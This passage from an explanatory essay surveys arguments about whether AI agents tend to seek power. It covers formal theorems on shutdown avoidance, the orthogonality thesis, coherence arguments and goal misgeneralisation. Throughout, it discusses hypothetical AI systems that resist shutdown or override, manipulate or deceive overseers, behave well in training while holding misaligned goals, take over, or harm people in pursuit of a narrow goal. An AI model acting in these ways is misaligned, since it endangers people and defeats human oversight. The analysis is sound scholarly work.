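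The paper conjectures that the tendency to keep options open extends to resources, so that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate them at the expense of others. It also says that researchers don't yet understand formally when seeking power means disempowering anyone else.

### Resources, imperfect agents and training

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had modelled resources directly in 2016. They divide the universe into regions and let the agent distribute its resources among them. What the agent can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there, and its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states. Suppose the agent doesn't care about one region, but some activity there would return all the resources it used and a little more, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a cheap lunch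 and prove that adding one to a plan never makes the plan worse if it uses only resources the plan had left idle. If the extra resources are useful anywhere else, the agent has a reason to take them.

An agent's indifference to a place therefore doesn't protect the people who live there, unless they can make their resources expensive to take.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimal behaviour made in Turner's earlier work. It requires only that a decision-maker be retargetable, meaning that a change in its settings can switch it from one kind of outcome to another. In one example, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the decision-maker walks Pac-Man into the ghost only on a 1. It maximises nothing, yet it survives on five of the six settings. A decision-maker that walks into the ghost on every setting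 isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it. If every setting that leads to death corresponds to n different settings that lead to survival, then at least n in n + 1 settings favour survival, leaving ties aside.

The paper also gives a reason to connect power-seeking with capability. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, whatever the rewards, so it isn't retargetable towards anything outside. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can probably learn to leave whenever the rewards favour it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are more retargetable in general, because people want methods that can teach a system many tasks. If so, present systems may look harmless partly because they can't yet carry out the long plans needed to keep power. That would support premise 3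 of the argument for danger by default, that better solvers find more of the harmful options.

But training doesn't choose goals at random, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only goals that fit what the agent did in training. They start from a known failure in a game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent with the goal of getting the coin would behave the same as one with the goal of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the trained agent still ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

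In their proof, the trained agent faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Training hasn't fixed the values of the new states it can reach. If a goal fits the training and makes the agent shut down, swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state the agent could visit repeatedly gives another goal that fits the training equally well. With this new goal, a sufficiently patient agent carries on. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown.

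This only partly closes the gap between random goals and trained ones. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks at random among all the goals that fit, and they list this among the simplifications they would like others to test. Their own example gives some reason to doubt this assumption. The CoinRun agent behaved wrongly in the new levels, but it went on doing something that had worked before. A goal that assigned fresh random values to every unfamiliar state would have produced much stranger behaviour. The less randomly goals generalise, the less we can infer about a trained system from the fraction n in n + 1.

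### Tarsney's decision trees

Each of these results assumes a particular kind of environment or goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a more general result. He represents a situation as a tree. At some forks the agent chooses the branch, at others chance determines it, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Once the agent has decided what it would do at each of its forks, it faces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

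Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which other researchers dispute, but he assumes very little about what it wants. He treats its goal as random, with three conditions: reshuffling a goal's values among the outcomes must give an equally likely goal, no region of possible goals may have zero probability, and the agent can't be indifferent between all outcomes, since it would then hardly count as an agent. He doesn't require the values to be independent or evenly spread.

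He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent with a random goal has to choose between a position with more power and one with less.

- Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose more power as less.
- It is strict if the agent is more likely to choose more power.
- It is absolute if the agent chooses more power with probability 1.

In each case, the statement has to be true for every distribution of goals that meets the three conditions. Which case applies depends on what "more power" means, and Tarsney compares four definitions.

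| A position gives more power if its lotteries... | Convergence |
|---|---|
| include all those of the other position, and others besides | Strict |
| extend beyond those of the other position in every direction | Absolute |
| include a relabelled copy of those of the other position, and others besides | Weak |
| extend in every direction beyond a relabelled copy of those of the other position | Strict |

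Survival usually fits the top row, because a living agent could do nothing and get the same lottery its destruction would have produced. Free information fits there too, or at least never leaves the agent with fewer options, since it can ignore what it learns. Money and computing power are closer to the second row if they help with whatever the agent might want. An agent will accept at least a small risk to gain this kind of power.

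The two-button world belongs in the third row because S isn't among the outcomes that stay open. The guarantee there is weak because a branch can gain options without becoming more likely to be chosen. Suppose one branch gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/2 and outcome 2 a probability of 1/3, while a second branch offers the same lottery with the two outcomes swapped. If the second branch also gains a lottery that makes outcome 2 more likely still, the addition appeals only to agents that prefer outcome 2, who would have taken that branch anyway. A random agent is still equally likely to take either branch.

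Tarsney concedes that the conditions in the first two rows are very demanding. Real choices seldom meet them, because almost every choice closes off something that another would have left open.

### Three outcomes against three

Suppose one button lets the agent choose among outcomes A, B and C, and another lets it choose among D, E and F. The two sets are the same size and share no outcomes. Relabelling the outcomes turns each set into the other, so a random goal favours each button half the time, and counting goals does not predict which button the agent will press.

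Suppose A, B and C are futures in which the agent works with people, while D, E and F are futures in which it has pushed them aside. Predicting that most goals favour pushing people aside would require showing that doing so opens up more futures. That is a claim about the world, and counting goals can't establish it. According to Thorstad, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off options, for instance by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with. Even if takeover led to four possible outcomes and cooperation to three, takeover would be best for only four goals in seven. The large majorities in the theorems come from lopsided comparisons, such as shutdown against everything else.

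Tarsney proves that no measure of power can score every position so that random agents always lean towards the higher score. His proof works for three or more outcomes and is easy to follow with four. A "veto" button lets the agent choose one outcome to rule out, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/3. A "boost" button lets it choose one outcome to raise to a probability of 1/2, and gives each of the others 1/6. The table shows the expected value of each button to two kinds of agent.

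| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please presses veto to avoid its one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please presses boost to get its one good outcome. If that bad or good outcome is equally likely to be any of the outcomes, both distributions of goals satisfy the rule about reshuffling. They break the rule against excluding goals, but mixing in a tiny share of all other goals fixes that and barely changes the odds. Whichever button a measure ranks higher, some acceptable distribution of goals makes a random agent more likely to press the other, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about what the agent wants.

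### When almost everything is within reach

This limit matters less near the top of the scale. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power could choose its favourite outcome, so no other position can be worth more to an expected utility maximiser, whether it is easy or hard to please. Absolute power is probably unattainable, but expected value changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so power that comes close is worth almost as much.

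Whether an agent would try for absolute power depends on how well it expects to do otherwise. Suppose that success brings its best outcome, valued at 1, and failure brings its worst, valued at 0. An agent that expects 0.5 without trying will try if the chance of failure is below 50%, but one that expects 0.95 will try only if that chance is below 5%. Tarsney also makes an exception for agents with very good alternatives, and another for agents that would have to give up a lot to make the attempt.

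His forecast therefore depends on the future balance of power. Convergence is a useful guide to how AI systems will behave if some of them are so capable that they have a good chance of near-absolute control. It is of relatively little use in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for that much power and trying to get it is risky. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

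One agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. When people want different things and won't defer, they at least partly compete for power.

### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

The main objection to using these theorems as forecasts is that possible goals aren't equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad illustrates the objection with his own values. He assigns 1 to helping an old lady across the street, −100 to robbing her, −150 to blackmailing her and −500 to murdering her. Most ways of reshuffling those numbers would make him a criminal. But his upbringing didn't assign them at random,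 and adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of arrangements that make him a criminal without making him more dangerous.

The same is true of the two-button world. If developers reliably train agents to value S most when people ask them to stop, 18 of the 24 arrangements still favour continuing, but hardly any actual agents will have one of those 18. If the training fails in new situations, the count may matter again, as Krakovna and Kramar argue. The disagreement is then about how training generalises, which a theorem about possible goals can't settle.

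Some defenders expect training to make power-seeking more likely than chance would. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking.

A system with misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn reward, which would strengthen the misaligned goals. This is a reason to distrust good behaviour in training, but it applies only if the system already has misaligned goals and considers how its supervisors will respond when it plans.

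The share of goals that favour staying on also depends on what counts as a separate state. Thorstad proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can never leave. In the two-button world, replacing S with ten such states would make stopping best for ten goals in 13. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, developers could make agents safe just by offering them Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would recognise that these states are all much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what it will do. A defender can reply that the futures open to a running agent differ in ways that matter for real goals, while the Dreamland states don't. That is plausible, but it relies on knowing what real goals are like.

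Montezuma's Revenge raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the player has five possible moves and dies unless it goes down the ladder. Four of the five moves lead to death, so counting moves suggests that most settings do too, but counting the situations the player could later reach suggests that most settings lead to survival. Turner and Tadepalli consider this second count, over final outcomes, more worrying and more relevant to useful systems, because people train systems to achieve results.

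In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's list and finds less convergence than Bostrom expected. He imagines an agent with random desires, where the value it places on each way the world might go is independent of the rest. Such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards the other items on the list, including survival and acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

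The two-button world shows how both this and the result about shutdown can be true, though they seem to contradict each other. Stopping is better than the complete plan "continue, then choose A" for half of all goals, and worse for the other half. Continuing is best for most goals because three plans begin with it. Chance reduces this advantage. If A, B and C each become a coin toss between two new outcomes, with values still spread evenly between 0 and 1, continuing is best for 67.5% of goals instead of 75%, because averaging two outcomes makes extremely high values rarer. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a more complicated case, and that the part of his argument to challenge was his way of assigning probabilities to desires. Under real goals, similar outcomes probably do have similar values, which his assumption of independence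 rules out.

Turner himself had doubts about inferring behaviour from rewards. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that reward changes a network during training without necessarily becoming the network's goal. Turner and Tadepalli cite the essay in a footnote, warning that a trained agent may not pursue reward outside the situations it was trained in. A system trained with a reward function is therefore not the same as an optimal policy for it. They speculate that different rewards would still instil different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. They also write that their results don't prove that anyone will build misaligned agents that seek power over the world.

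One reply to all these objections is to argue without counting goals or assuming a distribution over them. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled, needs time to achieve it, and sees no value in being corrected. If the goal doesn't depend on the welfare of the people who can override the agent, any chance of an override lowers how much the agent can expect to achieve, so it has some reason to make one less likely. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that is unsure of its goal and welcomes correction. Clark also concedes to Gallow that the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what the agent will do.

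To add the size to the two-button world, suppose continuing carries a penalty for the agent, perhaps because it would have to deceive or fight the people who want it to stop. Values are still spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the penalty is subtracted from the value of whatever the agent achieves by continuing. The table shows the share of goals for which continuing is still best.

| Cost of continuing | 3 outcomes stay open | 1,000 outcomes stay open |
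|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 89.9% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 74.9% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 49.9% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9.9% |

Adding options helps less as the penalty for continuing rises. With a penalty of 0.5, even an unlimited number of outcomes couldn't make continuing best for more than half of all goals. The penalty might come from the agent's own concern for people or from the risk of being caught, and the theorems don't determine either. This penalty lets the mathematics reflect Thorstad's distinction between wanting some power and wanting it regardless of the consequences.

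The prospect of a large loss protects people only from the methods that would cause it. Clark points out that an agent can reduce the chance of an override without removing anyone, for example by influencing its overseers or making itself indispensable. An agent that would never give up 0.9 to fight people might still give up 0.01 to make itself harder to switch off.

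## A machine asked to cure cancer as fast as possible

In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined asking a superintelligent machine to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours, the machine has read the entire biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given every living person several kinds of tumour to test the compounds on everyone at once, which is the fastest way to find a cure. Thorstad quotes the passage to illustrate the common worry that developers, unable to write down everything people value, reward a system for something simpler.

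Minsky's machine kills people for a goal that has nothing to do with them, but Russell's machine is meant to help people. Russell notes that someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds, or about nine million people a year. If the trials killed only 1% of the world's eight billion people, they would cause 80 million deaths, as many as cancer causes in nearly nine years. A machine whose goal was to save lives would reject the plan unless it brought the cure forward by about that long. Russell's machine would accept the plan to get the cure a day sooner, because its goal counts only the time until the cure and leaves out the deaths along the way.

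A very capable machine might do this because it misunderstood the request, because it understood the request but pursued only the stated goal, or because training gave it a goal that nobody intended.

### An answer from GPT-4o

Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best available, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to end suffering and save lives, and the plan would cause unnecessary harm.

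Thorstad connects this to a point that the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made in 2023. Developers of older systems had to write the goal as a formula, such as the number of minutes people spend watching videos, and the system ignored anything the formula left out. People can give a language agent its goal in ordinary words. The model inside it has learned from a vast amount of text what people usually mean by such a request and what they would object to, so it can recognise limits that nobody stated, much as a new hospital employee does.

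Two answers in a chat are weak evidence about what an agent with its own laboratories would do. Thorstad's second question named the harmful plan, which made a refusal likely. The answer to his first question is more informative, because the model could have proposed any plan and chose ordinary research. But a machine willing to infect people would have a reason to give the same answers. Thorstad observes that a system hoping to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans.

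The exchange does count against the version of the story in which the machine infects people because it doesn't realise they would mind, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on that version. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they expect a powerful AI to steer towards something that seems weird and pointless to us, with human extinction as a side effect. They write that the problem won't be foolish requests or AI systems that resent them.

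### The orthogonality thesis

A machine can know what people want without wanting it too. Suppose a program predicts how each of a million compounds affects a tumour and ranks them by how much they shrink it. If someone reverses the ranking, the same program finds the compounds that make tumours grow fastest, and its predictions are just as accurate. According to the orthogonality thesis, ability and goals are independent in this way for minds in general, with a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind can't represent a complicated goal, and an agent whose main goal is to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long.

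The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that people who use the thesis to warn of catastrophe rely on two different senses of "intelligence". They reduce the case for existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They find the first plausible for general intelligence, which means outdoing people in virtually every domain, and the second plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. But ethics is one of the domains people reason about, so they argue that a machine with superhuman general intelligence would reason about it better than we do, notice that its goal was bad, and change it.

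Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at Go. They ask why a machine that can reason about survival like Omohundro's chess robot, and even conclude that killing everyone would improve its chances, wouldn't also work out that killing everyone is bad.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine could consider this thought without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes a system less likely to accept some claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, because they are false. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is not bad when the number of wins stays the same, and a superintelligent machine will reject the claim that it is. "Bad" could instead mean something independent of the machine's goal, such as reducing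 the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine might then agree that the killing was bad, but it might not care about pleasure or suffering. Häggström concedes that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, leaves some of these issues unsettled.

Like Omohundro, he expects that a machine that reflected on its final goal would usually keep that goal, because it would judge any new goal by its current one. Asking for consent slows trials down, so Russell's machine would have no reason to start valuing consent.

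The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine that wanted only to make paperclips couldn't move beyond that narrow goal. Häggström replied that if it did, making paperclips had never been its real final goal. This answer protects the thesis by definition but makes it less useful for prediction, because nobody can tell in advance whether a real system's goal is fixed or one it would abandon on reflection. People change their goals quite often, and Häggström suggests that this comes from confusion about what we want rather than from superior intelligence. If so, a system trained on human writing might inherit some of that confusion.

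Häggström accepts that bargaining can change an agent's goals. In one of his examples, a more powerful machine that can read the paperclip maker's code orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker refuses, the powerful machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the paperclip maker agrees, the powerful machine will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip maker rewrites its goal.

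Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that, for this sort of reason, AI systems in very competitive environments might end up with nearly the same goals. That would conflict with the orthogonality thesis, because an agent's intelligence would influence its goals. This convergence wouldn't necessarily help people, because the shared goals would be ones that work well in negotiations with other powerful agents, and people might have little to negotiate with.

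Müller and Cannon's objection therefore doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, but the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Russell's machine could exist. How likely developers are to build it depends on how planning and training work.

### Whether the search itself is dangerous

In September 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky debated how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, in online chats that Soares moderated. Ngo thought AI systems might come to understand the world much better than people while being much less agentic. He used "agency" to mean, roughly, having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time. He argued that people seek power partly because they evolved in conditions that rewarded it, whereas a network trained on mathematics or science has no such history. It might become far better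 than any human at proving theorems without having any goals about the world.

Yudkowsky replied that it would be very hard to build a system that is excellent at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones, because the tasks have too much in common. He thought that doing difficult science and taking over the world also have much in common, including the search for actions that lead to a chosen result. He added that developers could perhaps train a system that was able to drive blue cars but refused to. His comparison is therefore about capability, and it is compatible with a system whose propensities are safe.

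Later in the debate he said that in some sense "it is the search itself that is dangerous" once the search is strong enough. As an example without a mind, he described a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will lead to more paperclips in the future. The time machine has no desires, but if killing its builders would in fact lead to more paperclips, a powerful enough search for paperclips will find that out. Similarly, giving everyone tumours would speed up drug testing whether a superintelligence or a graduate student came up with the idea.

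Ngo proposed a planner that takes a description of a hypothetical situation and a goal, and writes a plan that people can read and decide whether to use. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer, but objected that anyone could give the planner a description of the real world, and that a plan that would harm its readers in a hypothetical situation might also harm them in reality. In Russell's case, having a human reader would help a lot, because no research director would approve a plan to infect everyone. It would help much less if the harm came from a technical detail the director couldn't understand, or if the planner wrote the plan to manipulate its readers.

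Ngo hoped training could lead such a system to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be fatal if the system were designing nanotechnology, unless the share was so small that the system never completed a line of reasoning about how to kill its operators.

After the second chat, Soares compared an effective plan to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target. The plan must correct for obstacles, as one would refocus a laser in fog. But people who want to change or stop the plan are obstacles too, and we want the plan to correct for everything except them. In cancer research, a good plan would work around failed experiments, late deliveries and funding shortages, but not an ethics committee's refusal. Soares considered this an unnatural thing to ask for. Human researchers do it all the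 time, so it is possible, though most of them share the committee's purpose or fear the consequences of ignoring it.

Ngo had suggested that a mind could follow rules as naturally as it could pursue outcomes. Yudkowsky objected that reality is so complicated that getting good results from rules alone, without anyone thinking about results, would take a hopelessly large number of rules. The technology investor Jaan Tallinn, commenting on the debate, pointed out that people often prefer rule-bound colleagues anyway, accepting less competence because such colleagues are easier to trust. A rule can also limit a search for solutions without replacing it. "Never give anyone a disease without their consent" is a short rule, and Russell's machine could follow it and still have millions of compounds to test in other ways.

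Events since 2021 support parts of both positions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026 fits Ngo's expectation that AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing anyone. It is also consistent with Yudkowsky's position, since he had said that very little was impossible on his view of intelligence and that theorem-proving was one of the less dangerous skills. Ngo also imagined an agent that was very good at experiments lasting hours or days, but forgot what it was doing after a week or a month because nobody had trained it to keep going. OpenAI's agents have since kept working on the Navier–Stokes problem for more than three days. Such forgetting may have made earlier systems safer, but developers have strong commercial reasons to remove it.

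### Learning to want

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position in *Resources for Chapter 3*, another part of the book's online supplement, writing that building AI systems that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make those systems want things. In this sense, a system wants an outcome if it reliably steers the world towards it, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it has human-style feelings.

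In his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky had described how this could happen. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, small adjustments happen throughout its brain. No single part has to contain the goal of catching mice, but after many successes and failures the parts work together as if they had that goal. In the same way, training that rewards an AI for finishing experiments will strengthen whatever helped it finish them, including persistence and skill at getting around problems.

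This is a good reason to expect capable agents to want things in the behavioural sense. A research agent that reorders a spoiled chemical without being told to already wants things in this sense, to a small degree. But an agent can persist within a task and still stop when someone cancels it. It can also want a cure and want nobody to be hurt. Russell's machine, by contrast, wants only one thing, and the main reason to expect very capable agents to be anything like it is an argument about consistency.

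### Pumping money out of an inconsistent agent

Suppose an AI that manages a drug trial can exchange one compound for another for a fee of $1,000. It prefers compound A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, it pays to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It now has the compound it started with and $3,000 less. Its preferences would lead it to make the same trades again, a problem philosophers call a money pump.

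The coherence argument starts from cases like this one. An agent that doesn't behave like an expected utility maximiser can be led to accept trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. Very capable agents won't make such trades, so they will behave like expected utility maximisers.

Even if the argument worked, it wouldn't show that a capable agent would behave like Russell's machine. An expected utility maximiser can value speed, consent and the comfort of patients, as long as it weighs them against each other consistently. If it gives enough weight to people's health, it will leave them alone. Soares acknowledged this when he wrote that the theorems don't determine the direction of a coherent plan.

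There are also doubts about whether the argument works. It draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which says that an agent's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
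- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A after both options gain the same chance of turning into some third thing.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that this theorem includes no claim about losing money or anything else of value. Each condition needs its own money-pump argument, and he thinks the one for completeness fails.

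His objection rests on the difference between indifference and what he calls a preferential gap. Someone indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will prefer whichever pile gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar, in which case the two options weren't equal in value.

Suppose the research AI has a gap of this kind between a fast trial and one that is gentler on patients. It starts with the fast trial. Someone offers to swap it for the gentler one, and the AI may accept because it has no preference between them. They then offer to swap the gentler trial for the fast one with $1,000 less funding. The AI may accept that too, and end up with a worse version of what it started with.

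Thornley's remedy is never to choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. The AI has given up the fully funded fast trial, so it keeps the gentle one. This policy never forces the AI to act against its preferences, and nobody can exploit the gap to take its money. Because the policy depends on past choices, the AI could still pick either of the other two trials if the fully funded one had never been available. This answers the possible objection that the AI has simply come to prefer the gentle trial. Thornley's result removes a reason to expect that a very capable agent must measure everything it values on one scale, but it doesn't make an agent safe, since an agent with a gap between speed and safety might choose speed.

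Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that a money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to model how AI will behave, but he finds no such argument for continuity. This matters for Russell's example because an AI would violate continuity if it refused to accept any risk of giving people tumours without their consent, however small the risk and however large the benefit. Such an AI would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, a 0.1% risk or a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be wasteful, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, so money pumps don't rule out an absolute prohibition. The prohibition's weakness is practical. Almost anything a laboratory does carries some minute risk of harming someone, so an AI that took the prohibition literally might do nothing at all.

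Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid every possible money pump, because avoiding them all is worth less than it seems. A board of three directors, each with consistent preferences, can vote for X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Companies in highly competitive markets still make decisions by majority vote, presumably because the inconsistency rarely loses them much money or because voting has other advantages. In practice, people exploit one another through fraud, threats and better information, and consistent preferences don't prevent any of these. Full consistency also requires more computation than is feasible when an agent describes the world in fine detail. Bales thinks the pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push AI closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations it meets often, but perhaps not very close.

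His last objection is that one can describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function, so the description predicts nothing until someone specifies what the function contains. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...* makes the related point that a utility function can cover an agent's own actions as well as the state of the world they lead to. A trader that refuses to commit fraud can therefore be just as coherent as one that cares only about profit.

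### Systematic errors and scattered ones

Yudkowsky expects greater intelligence to make agents more coherent. In 2021 he said that human quirks already start to subside at the level of Einstein and von Neumann. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested the opposite, that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes less coherent and a single goal describes it less well. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. Bales mentions that this could happen because a more intelligent agent notices finer distinctions in the world and forms preferences about them, so it has more preferences to keep consistent.

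*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) puts the theory to the test by dividing a model's errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter when it attempts the same task many times. The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 milligrams and three models each choose a dose many times.

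| Doses the model chooses | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 mg | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 mg half the time, 14 mg half the time | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 6 mg half the time, 14 mg half the time | 0 | 16 | 100% |

The model that always chooses 14 is consistently wrong, as a system steadily pursuing the wrong objective would be. The model in the bottom row makes errors of the same total size, but in no consistent direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* compares such scattered failures to industrial accidents.

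In the paper's experiments, errors became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size differed across experiments, but larger models were more incoherent in several. In an artificial environment built to check the findings, variance made up a growing share of the error as models got larger.

This is evidence against treating Russell's story as a forecast. Infecting eight billion people would take weeks of coordinated work towards one goal, and present models' failures on long tasks look increasingly unlike that. But error-incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model gets better at pursuing any goal it has. If bias squared falls from 16 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, error-incoherence rises from 20% to 67% even though both kinds of error have shrunk. *The Hot Mess of AI* also measures error against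 a target the researchers chose. A model could make scattered mistakes on such tasks and still have a consistent preference about something the tasks don't measure, and a rare but consistent preference could do more damage than many scattered mistakes.

### Collecting keys instead of opening chests

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which Ngo co-wrote, distinguishes two ways a trained system can fail in unfamiliar conditions. In capability misgeneralisation, the system becomes incompetent. In goal misgeneralisation, it remains competent but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

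A 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how this can happen. They rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were more chests than keys, so keys were always worth having, and an agent that valued keys for their own sake did about as well as one that valued opened chests. In the test, keys outnumbered chests, and the agent skilfully kept collecting keys, most of which it could no longer use.

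A similar mistake could produce something like Russell's machine even if nobody gave it a badly worded goal. Suppose developers train a research AI in simulated hospitals, where there are always plenty of patients and every completed trial brings a cure closer. The AI might come to value completed trials for their own sake. If it then worked in a real hospital that ran short of patients, it would have a reason to make more people ill.

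Making the AI better at predicting the results of its actions wouldn't correct this. Ngo and his co-authors describe a system in which one component predicts what will happen and another judges how good the result would be. If the second component judges wrongly, better predictions only help the system get more of the wrong thing. This is the clearest case in which greater capability makes harm more likely, and it depends on the goal already being wrong.

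Thorstad accepts that goals can misgeneralise, and adds the example of an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful and then caused deforestation in new surroundings. But he thinks the problem shrinks as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. An agent that knows only a game with keys and chests may well confuse the two, but a language model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge can easily explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake, as GPT-4o did when he asked.

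Being able to explain the mistake is a capability, so it doesn't show what a model values. The point about variety is stronger. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong goals that an AI could pick up, and each new training environment has a 10% chance of exposing any given one by making it lead to low reward. After 50 environments, about five of the 1,000 would remain. After 100, there would probably be none. But this works only for wrong goals that lead to bad behaviour somewhere in training. An AI whose goal leads to bad behaviour only once it has enough power to ignore its supervisors would pass every test in which it lacked that power, and developers can't safely give an AI that much power as a test.

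Yudkowsky and Soares expect a great many such goals to survive, because they think training produces a messy collection of heuristics that happened to earn reward. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith responds to the worry that such motives would be too alien to be safe by arguing that strangeness alone wouldn't make a motive dangerous. An AI that inexplicably liked prime-numbered test tubes could be safe if it also refused to hurt people to get them, even in situations it had never met.

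In their 2021 debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how well training could instil something like that refusal. Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection optimised our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who want other things. Ngo replied that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't make them want it directly. He expected an AI trained on a lot of data rewarding obedience to end up with a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes override that instinct, but Ngo called a constraint that strong a pretty good starting point.

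On Ngo's view, GPT-4o's understanding of why infecting people is wrong matters, even though it doesn't show that the model cares. A system can learn to value consent only if it can represent consent, and language models can. But they can also represent what their supervisors will approve of. Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that intense optimisation tends to produce goals that only correlated with the target during training, and earning approval correlates with respecting consent whenever the supervisors can see what the system is doing.

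## Programs that play games, and agents that can alter the game

Stockfish, a free chess program, has a goal as narrow as that of Russell's cancer machine, and its scoring gives no weight to anyone's welfare. It also plays much better than any human, as Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) points out. Chess engines have combined superhuman skill with a single-minded goal for decades without harming anyone, so those two traits aren't enough to make a program dangerous. The engines are safe because the actions they can take are limited.

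### How a chess engine chooses a move

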